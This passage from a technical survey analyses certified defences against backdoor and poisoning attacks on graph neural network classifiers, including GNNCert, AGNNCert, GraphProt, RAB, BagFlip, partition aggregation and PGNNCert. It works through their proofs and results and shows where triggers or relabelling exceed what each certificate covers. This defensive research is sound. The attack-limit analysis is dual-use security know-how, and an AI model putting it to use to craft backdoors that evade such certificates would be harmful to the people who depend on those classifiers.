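| MUTAG | 19.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PROTEINS | 70.4 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DD | 518.8 | 17.3 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| COLLAB | 2,336.7 | 77.9 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| RDT-M5K | 227.7 | 7.6 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The attack success rates are for triggers of four nodes. The last column counts only graphs that were classified correctly before the trigger was inserted, so it does not measure overall accuracy. Its values were measured against one attack, whose triggers were not designed to work after the graph is divided.

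The certified results are weaker. On BITCOIN, certified accuracy for 13 changes is 44% with 30 parts and 58% with 50. The largest certificate for any graph covers 13 changes with 30 parts and 23 with 50. A four-node trigger can change four nodes and six edges, ten changes in total, so a certificate for 13 changes covers any such trigger. Six-node triggers need the larger certificates that are possible with 50 parts.

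Even 58% is a modest result, because a classifier that gave every graph the same label would be right about half the time. Yang and colleagues drew their 100 test graphs at random from the BITCOIN test set, which has 110 graphs of each class. The constant classifier's predictions would also be certified against triggers of any size. The result for 30 parts is below what that classifier would achieve, and the result for 50 is not far above it.

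The parts of these graphs are also nearly empty. An average BITCOIN graph has about 14 edges and 15 nodes, so with 50 parts at least 21 have neither an edge nor a feature. The network's input for these parts is only blank, unconnected nodes, so their votes depend on almost nothing particular to the graph. But an attacker still has to change something in a part to change its vote, so these votes can enlarge the certificate for whichever class they favour. This may be why certified accuracy rises when there are more parts.

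#### Where a budget of 20 costs little

Yang and colleagues report that certified accuracy for 20 changes is close to the network's accuracy without attack or defence in some cases, with a moderate gap in others. The default of 30 parts can never certify 20 changes, because that requires a margin of at least 40 votes.

Certification greatly reduces accuracy on some datasets, including MUTAG and PROTEINS. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the network misclassifying too many parts because it was trained only on whole graphs. When they fine-tuned it on parts of the honest clients' training graphs, certified accuracy rose considerably on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS but fell on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K. They suggest that the network has difficulty associating a large graph and its much sparser parts with the same label.

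Certified accuracy hardly changed as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 30%, apart from a slight fall at the top of that range. This makes sense because the certificate depends on the votes for clean graphs, which the attack is designed not to affect. An attacker who knew about the vote might instead poison the training data to shrink the margins. This would reduce the number of certificates, but those issued would still be valid.

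### AGNNCert: dividing by edge or by node

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, extend the approach to node classification and to attackers who add or delete nodes. Their first version divides the graph by edge, as GNNCert does, but they prove more about it. A node can influence other nodes only through edges, so an altered node, whatever its features, can affect other nodes only in the parts that contain its edges. It uses up one unit of the budget for each edge.

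This argument works for node classification. In graph classification, the readout also pools nodes without edges, so an isolated node with altered features could affect the result in every part. The defender has to leave isolated nodes out of the parts, but the paper's proof for division by edge omits this step.

A node with many edges can quickly exhaust the budget. Li and Wang's second version avoids this by dividing the graph by node. It replaces each edge between $u$ and $v$ with two arrows, $u \to v$ and $v \to u$, and lets messages travel only along the arrows. The part that an arrow belongs to depends only on the node where it starts:

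$$i_{u \to v} = \left(h[\text{str}(u)] \bmod T\right) + 1.$$

All arrows leaving $u$ are thus in one part, so $u$ can send messages only there. An altered node can therefore affect other nodes only in that part, no matter how many edges it has. Every node still appears in every part as a receiver, so each node to be classified gets $T$ votes. If the defender split the nodes into separate groups instead, each node would get only one vote.

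Graph classification again needs an adjustment, because the readout would also pool the receivers. Li and Wang remove from each part all nodes assigned to other parts, then add a blank node that receives an arrow from each remaining node.

#### The 13-node trigger in both divisions

The trigger that Zhang and colleagues used on Twitter has 13 nodes and can change up to 78 edges. How many votes it can change depends on how the graph is divided and on whether the nodes are new.

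| How the attacker inserts 13 nodes | Division by edge | Division by node, Li and Wang's bound | Division by node, counting affected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 13 new nodes | 78, plus one per edge to the old nodes | 13 | 13 |
| Changes edges among 13 existing nodes | 78 | 78 | 13, or 6 in graph classification |

Li and Wang's theorem confirms the figure of 13 for new nodes. But Zhang and colleagues' attack changes edges among existing nodes, and the theorem counts each changed edge separately, even when the graph is divided by node. The bound for this attack is therefore still 78.

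Counting the affected parts directly gives a much lower bound of 13. Every changed edge joins two of the 13 trigger nodes, so both of its arrows start at a trigger node. The arrows that start at these nodes lie in at most 13 parts. All other parts stay the same, so their votes don't change. Li and Wang do not state this bound, but it follows from their division. Their theorem gives 26 if we describe the attack as deleting the 13 nodes and adding them back with different edges.

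For graph classification, the count falls further. Each part keeps only the nodes assigned to it, so a changed edge affects a part only if both of its ends are in that part. At most six parts can contain two or more of the trigger's 13 nodes, so the trigger can change at most six votes. This assumes that the trigger doesn't change node features and that the defender recomputes any degrees within the parts. If the features change too, the limit is 13.

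Certifying 78 changed votes takes up to 157 unanimous parts, while certifying six takes at most 13. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and roughly 1,000 edges, so each of the 157 parts would hold about six edges. Each of the 13 parts in the division by node would have about five nodes and also about six edges, because more than 90% of the graph's edges join nodes in different parts and are dropped. The defender runs the network a twelfth as often, but each vote is still based on only about six edges. None of the papers on fixed division discussed here tested the Twitter graphs.

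#### Accuracy and certificates

Li and Wang used four datasets for node classification and four for graph classification. They trained the networks on clean graphs and on parts of those graphs. The table shows accuracy without an attack for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of graph neural network that averages the vectors of neighbouring nodes.

| Dataset | Task | No defence | Vote, division by edge | Vote, division by node |
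|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | node | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Citeseer | node | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| PubMed | node | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Amazon-C | node | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AIDS | graph | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | graph | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| PROTEINS | graph | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DD | graph | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The largest loss is six percentage points, and this also holds for the two other network types tested. Dividing the graph into more parts allows larger certificates but reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

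For node classification, certified accuracy is about 70% when the attacker can make 200 changes. For graph classification, it is about 60% at ten changes, and the largest certificates cover 25. Division by edge and division by node give similar figures but count different changes. With division by edge, a certificate for ten changes covers every edge-only trigger on five existing nodes. With division by node, it covers ten new nodes with any number of edges. By the direct count, it also covers the rewiring of 13 existing nodes, since this affects at most six votes.

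The paper gives 30 parts as the default for node classification and 300 for graph classification. It may have swapped these numbers, because a vote among 30 parts can certify at most 15 changes. A vote among 300 can certify at most 150, so the result for 200 changes must come from at least 400 parts.

Li and Wang also tried two larger applications. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, a vote among 80 parts reduced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.68. On graphs of C and C++ code, which the model labeled as vulnerable or benign, a vote among 30 parts reduced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69. Their largest certificates covered 50 changed edges and nodes on the Amazon network and 24 changed edges on the code graphs.

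The defender has to run the model once for each part, so testing on the Amazon graph took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. Dividing the graph is still much faster than sampling. On Cora-ML, either method of division took about seven seconds, while a randomized defence against added nodes, which drew 50,000 noisy copies, took 1,658.

All of these networks were trained on clean data. Li and Wang warn that their defence may be ineffective against attacks during training, because a backdoor could narrow the margin between the two leading labels. A narrower margin makes the certificate smaller, but the certificate remains true. They also note that comparing pieces of program code would be difficult, because an attacker can change many node numbers without changing what the program does.

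*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* applies the same division to the training graphs as well, but this requires separate base classifiers and gives a different guarantee.

### GraphProt: clustering before the vote

Some defenders can't retrain the network or look inside it, for example when a company rents access to a model. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) needs only the test graph and the labels that the network returns for several smaller graphs. It combines these labels by a vote similar to those above, but the smaller graphs don't come from a fixed division.

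The defence first tries to remove suspicious nodes. It splits the nodes into two clusters by their connections, then separately into two by their features, and removes those that fall in the smaller cluster both times. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defense-as-a-Service*, an earlier version of the work, that triggers often have unusual connections and features. They present the filter as a way to eliminate most triggers, whereas the later version aims only to reduce obvious anomalies. A trigger on existing nodes may well pass the filter if it leaves their features unchanged.

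From the remaining graph, the defence takes several subgraphs in one of three ways:

- GraphProt-R picks a random share of the nodes and keeps the edges among them.
- GraphProt-T groups the nodes by their connections and picks one at random from each group.
- GraphProt-TF does the same, then keeps a random share of the features and sets the others to zero.

The network labels each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The main experiments used five subgraphs, a node share of 20% and a feature share of 80%. On AIDS, where the average graph has about 16 nodes, each subgraph's label therefore depends on about three nodes.

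#### What the certificate assumes

The proof covers only GraphProt-R. It assumes that the defender draws a fixed number of nodes from the original graph at random, with replacement. It also requires a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's. One version of the proof covers triggers that add nodes, and another covers triggers that change the edges and features of existing nodes. Neither version makes assumptions about the network or its training, so both apply to a backdoored model.

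The theorems do not account for the clustering filter. A trigger can influence which nodes fall into the smaller clusters and so change every subgraph, including those without a trigger node. The choice of groups in GraphProt-T and GraphProt-TF has the same problem.

The counting argument from subsampling shows how large a trigger on existing nodes such a certificate can cover. If a graph has $n$ nodes and each subgraph results from $s$ draws, the share of subgraphs that avoid $r$ trigger nodes is

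$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^s.$$

This share must exceed one half even when the vote is unanimous. With 16 nodes and three draws, it is 0.54 for three trigger nodes and 0.42 for four, so the certificate can cover at most three. The attacks in the main experiments used five trigger nodes. Those experiments also took only five votes, which is too few for a certificate at the 0.999 confidence that Zhang and colleagues use, even if all five agree.

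*GraphProt* reports certified accuracy of 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, another set of molecules, in a separate test with 1,000 subgraphs. The measured accuracy on triggered graphs was higher, at 56.4% and 40.3%. The discussion of these results does not give the trigger size the certificates cover, so the certified accuracies are hard to compare with those of other defences.

#### What the experiments measured

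The measured reductions in attack success are much larger than the proof guarantees. The defence did not retrain the networks, which had been trained on poisoned data. The table averages the results for a GCN on six datasets under Xi and colleagues' attack. The last column compares accuracy on clean graphs with that of an undefended network trained on clean data.

| Network and defence | Attack success rate | Drop in clean accuracy |
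|---|---|---|
| Clean training, no defence | 15.6% | 0% |
| Poisoned training, no defence | 94.2% | 1.5% |
| Poisoned training, random noise and a vote | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| Poisoned training, GraphProt-R | 20.7% | 3.9% |
| Poisoned training, GraphProt-T | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| Poisoned training, GraphProt-TF | 14.1% | 6.0% |

The two variants without a certificate reduce attack success the most, to about the level of a cleanly trained network. One of them, GraphProt-T, also loses less accuracy than the variant with a certificate. A defender who chooses by these measurements would therefore give up the certificate.

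The small loss of accuracy is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues' vote was right less than half the time on Twitter when the network had trained only on whole graphs. Their copies kept all the nodes but only 10% of the node pairs, while GraphProt-R keeps fewer nodes and all the edges among them. This may preserve more of what the network needs, but the datasets also differ, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether the sampling method explains the difference in accuracy.

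On AIDS, larger triggers worked better against all three variants. Attack success rose sharply when the trigger reached about eight nodes, half the size of an average graph. Clean accuracy changed by less than three percentage points over the same range, so a defender who monitored only clean graphs would not notice that the protection had failed.

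## Certifying the training data by adding random noise

A certificate for the test graph leaves the backdoor in the network and does not protect against triggers larger than the certified size. A defender who controls training can instead try to prove that the poisoned samples did not change the prediction. Some of these proofs assume a limit only on the number of poisoned samples, so they hold for triggers of any size.

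One way to get such a proof is to randomize the training set, as random subsampling does with the test graph. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the training data, trains a network on each, and takes a vote over their predictions. A small amount of poisoned data can then shift only a limited share of the votes.

### A vote among networks trained on noisy data

RAB, the defence for image and tabular data by Weber and colleagues, has four steps.

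1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of every training sample, and leave the labels alone.
2. Train a network on the noisy data.
3. Repeat both steps with new noise until there are $N$ networks.
4. Let every network label the test input. The label with the most votes is the prediction, and the vote counts give a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's true share and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's.

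If the noise is much larger than the trigger, a noisy copy of the poisoned data could almost as easily have come from the clean data. A label that nearly all networks predict after training on noisy poisoned data would therefore also be the most common prediction among networks trained on noisy clean data.

The networks were trained only on noisy samples, so they do poorly on a test input without noise. Weber and colleagues therefore add noise to the test input, using a separate vector for each network that they generate from a hash of the network's file. This vector depends only on the trained network, so the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, adding this noise raised certified accuracy for very small triggers from about 20% to about 80%.

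### One budget for the number of samples and the size of the trigger

To derive the bound, write the features of all $n$ training samples as one long vector. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to sample $i$, which moves this vector by a distance of

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\delta_i\|_2^2}.$$

With noise, the clean and the poisoned training sets become two Gaussian clouds of the same width $\sigma$, with centres $\|\Delta\|$ apart. Suppose that the winning label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes in one cloud. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, gives the worst case for the other cloud. The winner loses most if its votes come from the training sets that lie furthest from the other cloud, on one side of a plane at right angles to the shift. Only the position along the shift then matters, so the problem reduces to a normal distribution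 in one dimension. If $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function, the winner keeps at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the runner-up gets at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The winner stays ahead if the first expression is larger than the second, which means that

$$\|\Delta\| < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

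If the attacker adds the same pattern $\delta$ to $r$ samples, then $\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, and the condition becomes

$$r\,\|\delta\|_2^2 < R^2.$$

The number of poisoned samples and the trigger's norm therefore share one budget, so an attacker who doubles the norm can poison only a quarter as many samples. The bound holds in both directions, so even a defender who has only the poisoned data can count votes on it and draw a conclusion about the clean data.

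The table applies the formula to the settings Weber and colleagues used for MNIST ($\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 networks and a confidence of 0.999). It assumes a unanimous vote, for which $R$ is about 1.23.

| Norm of the trigger | Poisoned samples covered |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151 |
| 0.2 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 |

These numbers show why Gaussian noise does not suit graphs. Adding one edge changes an entry from 0 to 1, a change of norm 1, so the certificate would cover only a single edge in a single training graph. The noise would also turn the 0s and 1s into fractions, so the result would no longer be an ordinary graph.

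Weber and colleagues tested triggers of norm 0.1, equivalent to changing one pixel by 0.1. For the one-pixel trigger, clean accuracy after training on poisoned data fell from 92.7% to 92.6% on MNIST and from 59.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Certified accuracy was between 9% and 25% across the three image datasets. They measured it only on triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network, so it would probably be higher on a full test set.

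The certificate also does not cover the attacker's label changes, because it compares the poisoned data with data that have clean features but still carry the attacker's labels. The prediction is thus independent of the trigger patterns in the training data, but mislabelled samples may still affect it.

### Bagging and BagFlip

A defender can close this gap with bagging, which trains each network on a small random subset of the training set, without added noise. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this old technique into a certified defence. The proof counts every network trained on a poisoned sample as compromised, so it holds however the attacker changed that sample or its label.

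This pessimism limits how many poisoned samples bagging can cover. If $m$ of $n$ samples are poisoned, the share of networks that never see one after $k$ draws with replacement is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

As with subsampling, this share must exceed one half. With 500 training graphs and 50 draws, the share is 0.55 for six poisoned graphs and 0.49 for seven, so the certificate covers at most six poisoned graphs, or 1.2% of the training set. Covering the 5% poisoning rate of the standard attack on graph classifiers would limit each network to at most 13 training graphs.

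BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. It draws a small sample of the training data, or bag, for each network, then randomly changes some values in the bag and in the test input. Because the noise may hide what the attacker changed, a bag that contains a poisoned example no longer has to be treated as fully compromised. The noise on the test input makes a joint certificate possible.

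### Noise on the edges of graphs

*Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (Kato, Meguro and colleagues, 2025) adapts BagFlip to graph classification. BagFlip would flip every entry of a graph's adjacency matrix with the same probability, whether the entry is a 1 (an edge) or a 0 (a missing edge). Kato and colleagues instead keep each 0 with probability $\beta_0$ and each 1 with probability $\beta_1$, because an edge and a missing edge may not be equally important.

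They train 1,000 graph convolutional networks, each on 50 graphs drawn without replacement from the training set and altered with noise. Each network labels its own noisy copy of the test graph. The certificate is joint because it covers an attacker who changes up to $b$ pairs in each of $p$ training graphs and up to $b$ pairs in the test graph. It assumes that the attacker leaves node features and graph labels alone, so, like RAB, it doesn't cover the relabelling in the standard attack.

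#### Counting the changed pairs

A sample of $e$ graphs from a training set of $n$ contains exactly $c$ poisoned graphs with probability

$$\frac{\binom{p}{c}\binom{n-p}{e-c}}{\binom{n}{e}}.$$

Counting the test graph, a network then receives $c+1$ altered graphs, with at most $(c+1)b$ changed pairs among them. All other pairs have the same distribution with and without the attack, so they cancel out of the comparison. The calculation therefore depends on the size of the attack but not on the size of the graphs. BagFlip's original calculation includes the size of the input, so a defender would have to repeat it for graphs of different sizes.

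The last step uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma again. For every noisy outcome, the defender computes the ratio of its probability under clean data to its probability under poisoned data. In the worst case, the winner's votes all come from the outcomes with the highest ratios. The probabilities of these outcomes under poisoned data add up to the smallest share of votes the winner can receive. The prediction is certified if this share exceeds the largest share the runner-up could reach.

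#### Results on four sets of molecules

The baseline is BagFlip with the same sampling and simplified calculation, so the two methods differ only in their noise. The table shows certified accuracy for several budgets.

| Dataset | Changed pairs per graph | Poisoned training graphs | Equal noise (baseline) | Separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1 | 10 | 63% | 71% |
| MUTAG | 10 | 5 | 16% | 55% |
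| DHFR | 1 | 10 | 18% | 40% |
| DHFR | 10 | 15 | 0% | 20% |
| NCI1 | 1 | 10 | 13% | 16% |
| NCI1 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 9% |
| AIDS | 1 | 500 | 0% | about 80% |
| AIDS | 40 | 15 | 0% | 73% |

A certificate that tolerates ten changed node pairs covers every trigger on five existing nodes, and one that tolerates 40 covers every trigger on nine. On AIDS, the certificate therefore holds against triggers on more than half the nodes of an average graph, placed in 3% of the 500 training graphs and in the test graph. The results on DHFR and NCI1 are much weaker, and are worse than those of a classifier that always returns the more common label.

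The AIDS results probably depend on information other than edges. The noise removes half of the edges and connects 40% of the unconnected pairs. In a tree of 16 nodes, it would keep seven or eight of the 15 true edges and add about 42 false ones. A network can learn little about a molecule's structure from such data. But the noise leaves the node features and the number of nodes intact, and the guarantee covers only attackers who cannot change them. This would explain how the prediction can provably stay the same when an attacker changes an edge in each of the 500 training graphs.

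#### Is unequal noise the reason for the gain?

Kato and colleagues attribute the improvement to separate noise levels for edges and missing edges. On MUTAG, they keep 80% of the 0s and 30% of the 1s, and on NCI1 20% of the 0s and 90% of the 1s. But their noise is also stronger than the baseline's. An edge that the attacker adds raises the chance of seeing an edge in the noisy copy from $1-\beta_0$ to $\beta_1$, a difference of

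$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 - 1.$$

If this difference is zero, the noisy copy contains no information about the edges, so neither the trigger nor the rest of the structure has any effect. The difference is 0.1 in all four chosen settings and 0.2 in the baseline, which keeps 60% of both kinds of entry. By a rough normal approximation, halving the difference lets the same vote withstand up to about four times as many changed pairs.

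Equal noise could reach the same strength by keeping 55% of both kinds of entry, but the baseline search moved in steps of 0.1, so it missed this value. It covered four settings, while the search for separate noise covered 36, and both searches selected the setting with the best certificates on the test graphs. The experiments show that stronger noise can help, but not how much of the gain comes from treating the two kinds of entry differently.

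The paper's rule for choosing the worst mix of added and deleted edges is also flawed. On MUTAG, it selects only deletions, even though with these noise settings one deleted edge can reduce a 99% share of the votes to 98.9%, while one added edge can reduce it to 98.5%. If the code follows the description, some certificates for separate noise are too large. This should matter little on AIDS, where additions and deletions do nearly the same harm.

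### Separate budgets for each part of the attack

BagFlip and its graph version need a new derivation for each combination of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea replace this with a general procedure. They combine bagging with noise on the features, the labels and the test input, and bound the effect of each part separately. The bounds use $f$-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

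In their worked example, each network trains on $k$ samples drawn with replacement, with Gaussian noise on the features. Up to $m_p$ of the $n$ training samples are poisoned, each by a distance of at most $\varepsilon_f$, and the test input moves by at most $\varepsilon_{te}$. If a bag contains $s$ poisoned samples, the total shift is at most $\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}$. Averaging over $s$ gives

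$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m_p}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m_p}{n}\right)^{k-s} D\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}\right).$$

The simplest choice of $D$ is the total variation distance, $D(r) = 2\Phi(r/2) - 1$. The attack can then move at most a fraction $\tau$ of the votes, so the prediction is safe if $p_A - p_B > 2\tau$. Other divergences in the family give tighter certificates, and they reproduce BagFlip's results exactly in the cases it covers.

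Bagging greatly reduces the shift. Suppose 600 of 60,000 samples are poisoned. RAB trains every network on all 600, which shifts the training set by up to $24.5\,\varepsilon_f$. A bag of 100 samples contains one poisoned sample on average, which shifts the bag by about $\varepsilon_f$. In tests on MNIST-17, a two-class version of MNIST, the combined method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. RAB's certificates had no value once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

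The benefit of limiting the change to each sample disappears quickly as the limit grows, though. On MNIST, the certificate for $\varepsilon_f = 2$ was almost the same as for unlimited changes, which bagging alone can cover. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only for datasets with two classes. With more classes, the noise removed too much of the information the networks learn from.

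Rose and Oprea tested the framework only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two-class versions of both. It could still fill a gap in the graph method, because it handles random flips and allows separate noise on the labels. BagFlip does not separate the label noise from the flips, so with 0/1 edges it cannot certify against relabelling when there are more than two classes. Rose and Oprea's formulas for flips assume the same probability for every value, so the unequal noise of Kato and colleagues would need a new bound.

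### Certificates from differential privacy

Noise can also be added during training rather than to the data. Differential privacy is a way to keep a trained model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training set. It requires that small changes to the data barely affect the distribution of possible results, which also limits the effect of a few poisoned samples.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use this connection to prove joint certificates. A random procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for neighbouring inputs $X$ and $X'$ and every possible event $B$,

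$$P(\mathcal{M}(X) \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal{M}(X') \in B) + \delta.$$

The privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $\delta$ that works for each $\varepsilon$. Here, the neighbours are any two pairs of training set and test input within the attacker's budget. The prediction provably stays the same if

$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_A - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_B - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) > 1.$$

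Privacy profiles are useful here because researchers have already worked them out for many training methods, and software can combine them. One of these methods is DP-SGD, which picks a random batch of samples at each step, limits each sample's influence on the update, and adds Gaussian noise to the result. Saxena and colleagues combine its profile with that of Gaussian noise on the test input. Their certificate covers an attacker who adds or removes up to $R$ training samples and also changes the test input by a limited distance. An added sample may have any features and any label.

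The method was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on graphs. The DP-SGD part should carry over to graph classification, where each graph is a separate training sample. Node classification would be harder, because one altered node can affect the updates for many of its neighbours. In both cases, noise suited to edges would have to replace the Gaussian noise on the test input.

A second result may be more useful for graphs. The defender divides the training data among $N$ networks, as in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), so that $R$ changed samples affect at most $R$ networks. If the networks label randomized copies of the test input with profile $\delta_b$, the combination has the profile

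$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

This joins a proof about training to one about the test input, and the latter can use any random procedure with a known profile, such as random subsampling of a graph. If subsampling keeps 10% of the node pairs in a 63-node graph, a three-node trigger affects at most 27.2% of the copies. With 100 networks and ten poisoned training graphs, the combined bound at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.272 \approx 0.345$. With two classes, a label would then need about 85% of the votes for a joint certificate, which would also cover relabelled training graphs. None of these papers reports whether networks that each train on 1% of the graphs could reach such a majority.

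### The cost in trained networks

Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Saxena and colleagues also need many networks for DP-SGD, but point out that the defender can train them in parallel and in advance. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training samples, Weber and colleagues showed how to compute the vote exactly, without sampling.

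Training fewer neural networks would make the certificates smaller. With RAB's settings for MNIST and a trigger of norm 0.1, a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against 56 poisoned samples with 100 networks, 151 with 1,000 and 255 with 10,000. The first tenfold increase in networks therefore multiplies the number of samples covered by about 2.7, and the second by about 1.7.

The graph method trains 1,000 networks, but each uses only 50 graphs, which limits the total computation. On AIDS, training all 1,000 for one epoch takes about as much computation as training 100 networks for one epoch on the full training set. Kato and colleagues also trained 100 networks for each of the 36 noise settings they tried, so the search required 3,600 networks per dataset, more than three times as many as the final vote.

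## Certifying the training data by splitting it among many models

The defences that add noise train a thousand or more networks, and a poisoned sample can reach many of them. A defender can instead split the training data so that each item goes to only one model. Tampering with an item can then change at most one vote, regardless of the trigger's size or the item's new label. The certificate holds with certainty, as it does with a fixed division of the test graph.

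### One training item, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi split a training set $D$ into $k$ parts with a hash function $h$:

$$P_i = \{\,t \in D : h(t) \equiv i \pmod k\,\}.$$

For images, $h$ is the sum of the pixel values, so tampering with one image doesn't move any other image to a different part. The defender trains one base classifier on each part and has all $k$ classifiers vote on the test input's label. As when a test graph is split into fixed parts, the prediction is safe if the number of changed votes is at most about half the vote margin.

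The proof also requires that an unchanged part always produce the same model. A trained neural network normally depends on its random starting weights and the order of its training data, so Levine and Feizi sort the items in each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part so the models are less likely to make the same errors.

Adding or deleting an item can change only one vote, but altering an item can change two. If the hash depends on the item's contents, the altered item may go to a different part, so one model loses the original and another receives the altered version. The defender can avoid this by assigning items based on something the attacker can't change.

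Levine and Feizi do this in a second version of the defence, for attackers who change only labels. They sort the items without using the labels and assign them to parts in order, so a relabelled item stays in its part. Since the items themselves are clean, every model can also learn from all of them unlabelled, and only the labels have to be split. The table shows how much this helps. Its last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. These are added or deleted images in the rows for any change, and wrong labels in the other rows.

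| Dataset and attack | Models | Images or labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
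| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

On MNIST, models trained on 20 images each are right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over nine digits. With two classes, every wrong vote goes to the same label, so weak models are much less useful.

### Forty-nine poisoned graphs on Twitter

The figures below come from applying Levine and Feizi's theorem to the published settings of Zhang and colleagues' attack. Levine and Feizi did not test graphs, and the figures have not been checked experimentally.

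The standard attack alters 49 of the 987 training graphs, or 5%. If every altered graph stays with its original model, the attacker can change 49 votes, so the winner must lead by about 98. This takes at least 98 models. With exactly 98, each model trains on about ten graphs, and all of them have to agree. With $k$ models, the winner needs a share of $\tfrac{1}{2} + 49/k$ of the votes, so adding models lowers the required share but leaves each model fewer graphs to learn from.

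| Models | Training graphs per model | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 10.1 | 100% |
| 150 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 200 | 4.9 | 75% |
| 300 | 3.3 | 66% |

A network trained on all 987 clean graphs is right 71% of the time, so networks trained on five graphs each are unlikely to vote three to one for the correct label for many accounts. If altering a graph can also move it to another model, the required lead doubles to about 196 votes. Even a unanimous vote then needs about 196 models, which leaves about five graphs for each.

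Bagging has nearly the same limit, 13 graphs per network at this poisoning rate. The limit is slightly higher because some of bagging's random samples contain several poisoned graphs, while a certificate for a fixed split must assume each poisoned graph corrupts a different model.

A poisoning rate of 1% is easier to certify against. Certifying against ten altered graphs requires a lead of about 20 votes, which 50 models trained on 20 graphs each can reach with a vote of 35 to 15. Such a certificate would cover triggers of any size. It would also cover the relabelling, which the noise-based certificates of Weber and colleagues and Kato and colleagues do not.

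### PGNNCert: splitting every graph among all the models

PGNNCert, the defence in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, splits the graphs themselves instead of giving whole graphs to different models. Giving out whole graphs doesn't work for node classification, where there is usually only one graph, and it treats a graph with one extra edge as entirely corrupted.

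1. Divide each training graph into $S$ subgraphs, using the division by edge or by node from AGNNCert. Every subgraph keeps the label of the whole graph.
2. Collect the subgraphs with index $i$ from all the training graphs, and train model $i$ on them.
3. Divide the test graph in the same way, let model $i$ label subgraph $i$, and take a vote.

As before, the vote margin determines how many models can change without altering the prediction. Two theorems bound how many models each kind of change can affect.

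| Change to the training data | Division by edge | Division by node, node classification | Division by node, graph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Add or delete a node | 1 for each of its edges | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite a node's features | 1 for each of its edges | 1 | 1 |

An edge counts twice in the middle column because its two arrows may lie in different subgraphs. In graph classification it counts once, because it remains only in a subgraph that contains both of its ends.

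#### Why relabelling defeats it

If an attacker changes only the label of one training graph, all $S$ of its subgraphs get the wrong label, and each model trains on one of them. This may change every vote, but even a unanimous result can withstand changes to at most half of the votes. In node classification, every model trains on all the labelled nodes, so one wrong label also reaches every model.

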